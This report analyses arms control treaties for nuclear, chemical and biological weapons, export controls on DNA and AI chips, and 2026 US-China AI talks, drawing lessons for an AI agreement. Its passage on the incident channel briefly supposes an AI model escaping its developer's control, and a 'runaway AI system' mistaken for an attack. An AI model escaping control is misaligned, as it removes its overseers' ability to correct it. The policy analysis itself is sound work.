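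New START, in force from 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It dropped the permanent factory inspectors but allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections between them when the pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. The treaties account for only part of this decline, because the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for such large arsenals.

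A political dispute, rather than a failure of verification, disrupted New START. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would respect the treaty's limits, but they could no longer confirm each other's compliance. In Barrett's model, a treaty between two countries always holds. The model omits the possibility that a government will use an agreement that benefits it as leverage in an unrelated dispute, as Russia did.

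New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States preferred a new agreement that would include China, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026) in *How the American "better" became the enemy of the good*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Even if both sides kept that deal, the two largest arsenals have had no binding limit since the treaty expired.

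China has little reason to help. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits would either require the other two to give up most of their weapons or allow China to build far more. The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Vladimir Putin said their declaration would not force any country to comply.

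### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans developing, making, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and requires states to destroy any they have. It has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance.

Each party declares its weapons, its former weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern. The convention lists these chemicals in groups, according to how directly they serve as weapons. Sarin and other nerve agents are in the strictest group, while a lower group includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. OPCW inspectors watched the declared weapons being destroyed and routinely visit civilian plants. The ban depends on a chemical's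 purpose, so it also covers unlisted toxic chemicals, such as chlorine, when somebody uses them as weapons.

A party that suspects another can request a challenge inspection of any site, on as little as twelve hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. Most international bodies act only if their members vote to, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. That takes 31 votes, so the inspection proceeds if eleven members decline to stop it.

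No state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to request a challenge inspection of another state. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would invite a challenge in return, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. That right may still deter some cheats, but nobody has tested whether an accused state would let the inspectors in.

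The convention's great success has been destroying the declared stockpiles. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's extended deadline. The work ran late mainly because it is hard to burn or neutralise the agents safely near people's homes, and neither country used the delay to rebuild its arsenal.

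These states gave up less than the tonnage suggests, because gas is a poor weapon against troops with masks and protective suits, and an enemy can reply in kind. Paul Scharre, in a chapter excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, points out that the European powers did not use gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War, while Japan used it against China, which had no gas of its own. In his view, governments hold back because they fear retaliation, and formal treaties do little to restrain them. A treaty mostly makes clear to everyone what is prohibited.

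Syria could use chemical weapons against people who had no way to retaliate. In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, by some estimates more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes. The threat led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under a US-Russian deal, after sixteen years of invitations had failed. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed during the civil war.

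But Syria had kept part of its chemical weapons programme. Its forces went on using chlorine, and in 2017 they used sarin again. OPCW teams established what had happened from samples, victims and witnesses. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation with the United Nations, so in 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation name the culprits itself. In 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Syria lost little by this, and Wasil and colleagues describe the case as largely unresolved. That changed only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW said there might be more than a hundred sites to examine, far more than Assad had declared.

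Russia has since been a harder problem. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, but the OPCW at first judged the evidence too weak to open an investigation.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It had 187 parties by 2024. Israel has never signed it, and Egypt has signed but not ratified it. The convention has no inspectors. Parties are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but little more than half do so in a typical year. Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in the office that collects these reports, whereas the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, has about 500 employees.

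Governments accepted this in the early 1970s because they saw little military use for biological weapons. Germs work slowly, depend on the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union, however, thought the weapons were worth having. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in its programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having given theirs up.

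The Soviet programme, Biopreparat, began in 1973, after the Soviet Union had signed the convention, and lasted until 1991. It produced anthrax and smallpox in large quantities and prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and some Western experts believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. Alibek followed in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth about Sverdlovsk. Russia also agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits broke down within a few years.

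So even after a leak killed dozens of people, outsiders remained unsure for thirteen years. Inspectors with strong powers can do better. In 1995, UN inspectors in Iraq showed that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted making biological weapons. But these inspectors were working in a defeated country under sanctions, and no state would grant such access voluntarily.

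In 1991, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked experts to study ways to verify compliance, and negotiators later drafted a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, which left the convention without a verification system. American officials worried that the protocol could expose the secrets of their drug companies and biodefence laboratories. They also argued that it would not catch cheats, because a proliferator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", as the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said. He was probably right, but even an imperfect system could have made cheating riskier.

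In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including its verification, and talks resumed. The group had not agreed on a set of measures by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but he gave no details.

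AI could plausibly search publications, purchases, satellite pictures and outbreak reports for signs of a weapons programme, but this would not be enough. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of which are making weapons, and a system flags 90 percent of those five and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag four or five laboratories that are making weapons and about 100 that are not. Somebody would have to visit all of them to find out which were which, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that.

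### Why the results differ

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a secret programme | High | Moderate | Low, unless it is very large |
| Visibility | High for reactors, lower for enrichment plants | Moderate for stockpiles, high for use | Low |
| Military value | Very high | Low against protected troops, higher against civilians | Uncertain |
| Civilian overlap | Limited, since power stations don't need weapons-grade material | Large | Almost complete |
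| Who checks | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody |
| First sign of the main breaches | A lost war (Iraq), samples (North Korea), exiles (Iran) | Victims (Syria) | Defectors (Soviet Union) |
| Failure it mainly addresses | Tragedy of the commons | Tragedy of the commons | Tragedy of the commons |

The checks are weakest for biological weapons, where cheating is easiest, partly because biology is hard to inspect and partly because governments that expected little from the weapons saw no need to pay for inspection. The chemical weapons treaty started from the best position, because few armies wanted the weapons and the stockpiles were too bulky to hide easily. Nuclear programmes are so expensive and conspicuous that few states have attempted one in secret, but North Korea valued the bomb enough to accept sanctions and isolation to get it.

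All three treaties were written for rival states that might arm because they feared the others would. None does much about the unilateralist's curse. The biological convention shows this most clearly, because it forbids work on germs only when the work has no peaceful justification. The scientists who made H5N1 influenza spread between mammals meant to help prevent a pandemic, so their work did not violate it. Scharre finds that bans based on intent last better than bans on particular devices, since nobody can predict how a technology will develop. However, bans based on intent do not restrain well-meaning people who misjudge the risks.

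### Did the treaties cause the restraint?

In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1964. Nine have them today, and only three acquired theirs after the NPT entered into force, as AI Safety Fundamentals points out. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Libya abandoned its programme in 2004.

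The treaty is only one possible cause, since many states that could build a bomb rely on an American promise to defend them. States also choose whether to join a treaty, and those that don't want the bomb are the most likely to promise not to build it. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want nuclear weapons and half of those 20 will try to build them, whatever they have signed. If the 80 other states join along with 4 of the 20, 2 of the 84 members will try, or about 2 percent. Among the 16 outsiders, 8 will try, or 50 percent. The treaty would appear to cut proliferation by a factor of about twenty even though it had no effect.

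In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from states' existing willingness to join such treaties. They estimated that willingness from each state's record with other treaties, then compared similarly willing states inside and outside the NPT. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members, but it is not conclusive. Few states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, and a government that privately loses interest in them and then signs will look like one that the treaty restrained. The method could also understate the treaty's effect if the NPT made nuclear weapons less acceptable even to states outside it.

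Self-selection also distorts the evidence on sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has kept states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The states that start one anyway have little to lose from sanctions and are the least likely to give in. Sanctions therefore seem ineffective when imposed, even though the threat of them has deterred other states.

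The broadest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), is much less favourable to treaties. It collected 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 that met a higher standard. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security mostly did not. When a treaty did have an effect, it seemed to come more from changing what governments regarded as normal than from slow legal processes. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective.

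This average is a poor guide to any single treaty, and it combines promises that require little change in behavior with demanding ones, the "depth" problem that Downs and colleagues raised. Self-selection could also explain the finding on enforcement, since governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties that they already want to work. Still, the finding is consistent with the theory that deep agreements need penalties, and with the record in Syria, where the government responded to a threat of air strikes but not to the loss of its vote. However, using force can make monitoring harder, as the missing Iranian uranium shows.

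### Lessons for AI

On these measures, AI combines some of the least favourable features of the three technologies. Its potential military value may rival that of nuclear weapons, and its civilian and military uses overlap as much as biology's. Large data centres are about as visible as nuclear plants, but research on algorithms is less visible. According to a study excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much a state gains from having more. Once a state can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads gain it little, so it can safely accept a limit. Nobody has identified a comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

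Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification, because inspections served the nuclear and chemical regimes well and the biological regime suffered without them. The breaches support this conclusion, but outsiders gave the first warning in most of the major cases. Inspectors were most useful afterwards, when they could establish what a state had done and how much was left. This strengthens the case for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and letting inspectors follow up their reports.

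A rule that everyone can recognise would also help. Scharre cites Thomas Schelling's argument that "no gas" is easy to agree on, while "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. Complete bans have a better record than complicated rules of use. Governments are very unlikely to agree to "no AI", and a ceiling on computing power is closer to "some gas", because the number is arbitrary and somebody will always want to raise it.

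Wasil and colleagues also find that successful bodies give the most capable states more influence. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. An AI body might reserve seats for the United States and China in the same way. Wasil and colleagues also recommend sharing benefits and hiring enough technical staff to keep up with new technologies, since both New START and the biological convention struggled with ones that their drafters had not foreseen.

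Treaties should also plan for departures. Finke examined a range of arms and environmental treaties and found that they mostly say how a single state may leave, and that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. For a limit on AI training, Finke proposes four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the remaining members would need time to respond to a newcomer. North Korea's one-day exit suggests two more rules. Inspectors must stay until the notice period ends, and notice from an earlier threat to leave must not count toward a later withdrawal.

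Enforcement is the part of these treaties that would work least well in an agreement on AI. The IAEA and the OPCW can report a serious breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China could each veto any penalty for breaking an AI agreement. They would have to penalise each other directly, and the options for doing so can be very limited. When Russia suspended New START, for example, the United States responded by cancelling the visas of Russian inspectors.

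## How can an agreement reach those who have not joined it?

When Russia suspended New START, the United States could at least accuse it of breaking a commitment. No one can make that accusation against a state that never joined a treaty. This limitation matters much more under the unilateralist's curse than under the tragedy of the commons.

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, suppose that twenty actors can each take a harmful step (V* = −1), with the same errors as before. Suppose also that a treaty reliably restrains its members. Only the N actors outside the treaty can then take the step by mistake, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8413^N. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a shared resource that all twenty actors damage equally.

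| Members | Outside | Chance that someone takes the harmful step | Damage to the shared resource that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 15 | 92.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 82.2% | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 49.9% | 20% |
| 19 | 1 | 15.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In a commons, each new member removes 5 percent of the damage to the resource, whether it joins first or last. Under the unilateralist's curse, the first member to join lowers the chance of harm by 0.6 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 15.9 points.

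In practice, a commons treaty does worse than the table shows if factories move to countries outside it, which is why the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. A treaty against the unilateralist's curse does better than the table shows if the actors share some of their errors, because it is then less likely that at least one outsider is wrong.

The agreement does much worse if the optimists are the ones who stay out. Suppose that states judge the step before deciding whether to join, and only those that think it is harmful sign the agreement. On average, about seventeen of the twenty would sign, but the step would still go ahead 96.8 percent of the time, because all the signatories would have held back anyway.

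Members therefore have a reason to limit what outsiders can do, whatever the outsiders think. If four actors are outside and the members can deny three of them the means to act, the chance of harm falls from 49.9 to 15.9 percent, as if those three had joined. To deny outsiders the means, members need a bottleneck, which is something that the step requires and that few suppliers control.

| Bottleneck | Who holds it | Main gaps | How fast it erodes |
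|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade nuclear material and the equipment to make it | 48 exporting governments | Nuclear-armed states outside the group, smuggling | Over decades |
| Chemical and biological ingredients and equipment | About 40 exporting governments | China and Russia are outside the group, and many items have ordinary uses | Over years |
| Made-to-order DNA | Synthesis companies and makers of benchtop machines | Privately funded buyers, most other countries, machines already sold | Over years |
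| Advanced AI chips | A few companies and their governments | Chips already sold, smuggling, China's own production | Over years, or overnight if policy changes |
| Trained AI models | Their developers, until they publish them | Every model already published | At once |

### Uranium, centrifuges and their sellers

The earliest attempt to control a bottleneck failed quickly. In 1944 the United States and Britain began buying up the world's known high-grade uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore, but the Soviets tested one in 1949.

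Uranium enrichment is easier to restrict than access to uranium, because the equipment is hard to make. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on a list of sensitive items and on conditions for selling them. The Australia Group has done the same for chemical and biological materials since 1985. Members of both groups write the rules into their own export laws without a treaty, and buyers have no say in those rules.

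But sellers face a version of the unilateralist's curse, since a buyer needs only one willing seller. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands, later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of the parts for Libya came from a factory in Malaysia, which belonged to neither group. Even so, the controls delayed buyers. Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006.

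### A duty on every state

The exposure of Khan's network helped persuade governments that export controls in a few dozen countries were not enough. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires all states to deny support to any "non-State actor" seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw such attempts. States must also account for dangerous materials, physically protect them, and control their borders and exports. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, the Council could impose these duties without asking each state because it declared the spread of such weapons a threat to international peace, which allowed it to make binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

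The *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) of the 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution, counted 185 states that had reported on their measures and eight that had not. But a report is weak evidence that a state's system works, and only 39 states had submitted a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution. More than 21 years after its adoption, the chair still called full implementation "a long-term task".

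The Committee has little capacity to check on states. Only six of its nine expert posts were filled in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Any Committee member can block the experts' proposals, and the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia wants the Committee to direct the experts strictly. According to a United Nations summary of a Council meeting, South Korea also questioned whether the checklist for assessing states, last revised in 2017, keeps up with new technology.

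Resolution 1540 is still the clearest precedent for reaching actors who never consented. It covers firms, small groups and individuals through the governments that have authority over them. However, it does not restrain a state's own weapons programme. Its criminal ban also concerns weapons, so it does not apply to a laboratory that does risky work for peaceful reasons, although the duty to secure materials still does. The Security Council could pass a similar resolution on AI if none of its five permanent members vetoed it. They seem more likely to accept one aimed at criminal groups, which they all have reason to fear, than one aimed at their own companies.

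### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA online from specialist companies, which can ask who is buying it and why. Until recently, American companies screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the US government made screening a condition for the research it funds. *The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by *Science*, reports that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which verify their customers and check orders for sequences of concern. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

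Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. But the policy has large gaps, since it does not cover buyers without federal money, sales outside the United States or benchtop machines already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that biologists can also alter organisms without ordering new DNA. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a lot to do quickly and is not assured of enough money.

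Some of these gaps would be easy to narrow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend screening to all buyers and that the legal text already exists. In other countries, the American market may partly substitute for a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers, while Britain, the European Union and New Zealand pursue their own initiatives.

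*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder: more than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If nine in ten of the suppliers that screen do it well, a worrying order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would be screened effectively about 72 percent of the time. That would catch many careless buyers. A determined buyer would not choose at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep outsiders uncertain about which suppliers are lax.

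### What falling costs do

A benchtop machine lets a laboratory make what it once had to order, so each machine sold weakens suppliers as a point of control. More generally, a technology that only governments can afford at first may come within reach of companies, then small groups, and eventually individuals. Most of them will be careful and well-meaning, but the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the risk and go ahead.

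Suppose each actor has a 1 percent chance of causing the harm, through misjudgment or malice. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 3.9 percent with four actors, 33 percent with forty, and 98 percent with four hundred. A control that stops nine in ten attempts lowers the risk from four hundred actors to 33 percent, the same as the risk from forty actors with no control. A tenfold rise in the number of capable actors therefore cancels a tenfold improvement in the controls.

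There are only about 200 governments, so they can negotiate with one another, but they cannot negotiate with every laboratory and hobbyist, some of whom will acquire the capability only after the treaty is in force. Once the technology is cheap enough for hobbyists, the agreement depends on what each government does at home and on defences that work no matter who causes the harm.

### The supply of AI chips

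Frontier AI has not reached that point. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build a draft treaty around this bottleneck in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under the treaty, the two countries would therefore deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment. They would offer states that joined access to AI infrastructure, sanction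 those that held out, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort.

The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second each, they would take about four years to reach the forbidden total, so a small hidden cluster poses little threat at first. But if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, after two years the same sixteen chips could do in one year what had taken four. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research on algorithms for this reason.

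No such treaty exists. The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips since October 2022, but its aim is to stay ahead of China, not to enforce a joint limit. Chinese companies soon found ways around the controls. One was to rent the chips in a third country, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls "a path of least resistance".

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions, according to the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The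 threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Centres that already sell such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The threshold is less than a tenth of the size at which outsiders could probably detect a data centre from public information, so enforcement will depend mostly on operators finding out who their customers really are.

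### Time gained and trust lost

There is some evidence that the controls slow China down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Its rival Z.AI also fell behind schedule, though one cause, separate from the supply of chips, was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

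Such a delay could help an agreement. In Gan's model, a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which leaves more time to respond, so monitoring can be slower and cheaper.

The delay may not last, because controls also give a rival a reason to build its own supply. Rhodium Group's *all in*, an analysis of the October 2023 American rules, described them as a bet that time was on America's side even as China sped up its efforts to replace American technology. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that American officials repeatedly underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. Developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. Z.AI now says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter model match models about three times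 as large.

The United States has also loosened its own controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on certain chip sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the amount sold to users in the United States. The stricter rule on remote access followed ten months later. These reversals give foreign governments reason to doubt that any access they negotiate will last.

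The strongest argument against the controls is that they could make an agreement harder to achieve. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose relies on China to help track every new chip, and outsiders would find it harder to track chips from a separate Chinese industry built to escape American pressure. The controls may also add to distrust between the two countries, but nobody has measured by how much, and the rivalry would exist without them. The evidence suggests that the controls cause a delay of months, perhaps a year or two, which is valuable mainly if governments use it to negotiate. The United States could even offer China access to chips in return for inspections, as long as China still wants the chips.

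### Models that anyone can download

Chip controls do not reach a model that a developer has already trained and published. Once the weights are online, anyone can copy them, change them or remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights. The release of a dangerous model would be a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because it takes only one developer that thinks publication is safe.

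Many of the leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, and their use is growing fast. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, showing that Chinese models grew from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang concludes that the Cold War hotline is the wrong template for AI, because nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states and stay in known places, while most AI risk is not confined in this way. This is right about the use of existing models, but less true of building the next frontier model, which still takes a large data centre and a great deal of money.

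The United States now has few rules on model weights. The November 2026 rule that tightened access to chips also abolished the export category for weights. That category had never covered published models, and the government had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce it. Governments may be reluctant to restrict open publication because it lets researchers examine models and means users don't have to depend on a few companies.

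An agreement could require its members to test models before their companies publish the weights, and to hold back models that fail. It could not bind a developer in a non-member country, although a shortage of chips would limit what that developer could train. A shortage would also partly limit the use of published models, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes a data centre. But an outsider that downloads the weights does not have to repeat the original training and would need to train only what it wants to add.

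## How close are governments to an agreement on advanced AI?

The United States and China could do more than anyone else to restrain frontier AI, but they have not agreed on any limits to it. In 2026 they promised to keep talking about its risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Other governments have signed a treaty on AI and human rights, but it does not cover military uses or most research. Strict agreements exist only as drafts by researchers.

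### Three summits

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, their delegations discussed "guardrails" for AI. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they also planned a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. This was an easy place to start because both governments have reason to fear such groups.

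Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Officials discussed AI within the regular trade consultations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as the first AI dialogue under that mechanism. (American and Chinese officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.)

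Of the three summits, only the one in Washington produced AI commitments that both governments have published. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. Its seventh item sets up a channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announced the same channel and dialogue, but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

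Neither the U.S. nor China has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. These details will decide whether either government uses the channel. A government that reports a model escaping its developer's control also reveals roughly how capable that model is, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

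On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries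 to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on guardrails.

Bessent announced a further understanding the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Moments later he spoke only of "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. Even the broader version requires little, because an officer who approves an AI system's list of targets in a few seconds is still "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

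Biden and Xi made a more limited promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that promise. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons, but so far only one side has reported it.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed | Agreed | Whether it can decide anything |
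| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | What to report, and what happens next |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Not on the September list | Whether the two sides would share results |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump says both leaders favour them | Xi calls for coordination on safety | What they are |
| Military decisions | Bessent says humans must be involved | Xi calls for human control of AI in general | Which decisions, and what the human must do |

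Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The G20 is unlikely to make rules on AI, because the United States has asked it not to.

### Does any of this bind?

In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Bahrain and Qatar as a treaty because they recorded definite commitments. The September announcements look very different, since each government issued its own list and committed only to exchange views and set up a channel. Even if these commitments were legally binding, both countries could honour them without changing any AI model. Remarks in television interviews are even less binding than the announcements.

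Turning any of this into a treaty would be difficult in the United States, where ratification requires two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a political deal alone, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran deal.

The Washington summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. A quick warning might stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack.

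Exchanging test results before release would do more, because it reduces the unilateralist's curse. Suppose two developers, with the errors assumed earlier, could each publish a harmful model (V* = −1). If each relies on its own estimate, the chance that at least one publishes is 29.2 percent. If they pool their estimates and act on the average, the chance falls to 7.9 percent. But Bessent spoke of exchanging testing practices, not results. If both countries only adopt the same tests, they will tend to miss the same dangers.

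None of these steps does much to prevent the tragedy of the commons, because a government that understands the danger and races anyway can join a dialogue without giving anything up.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. The first meeting is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules.

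The panel could reduce the errors behind the unilateralist's curse by giving governments a common account of the facts, although governments that rely on it will also share its mistakes. It would do less to prevent the tragedy of the commons unless it could locate a danger threshold far more precisely than scientists now can.

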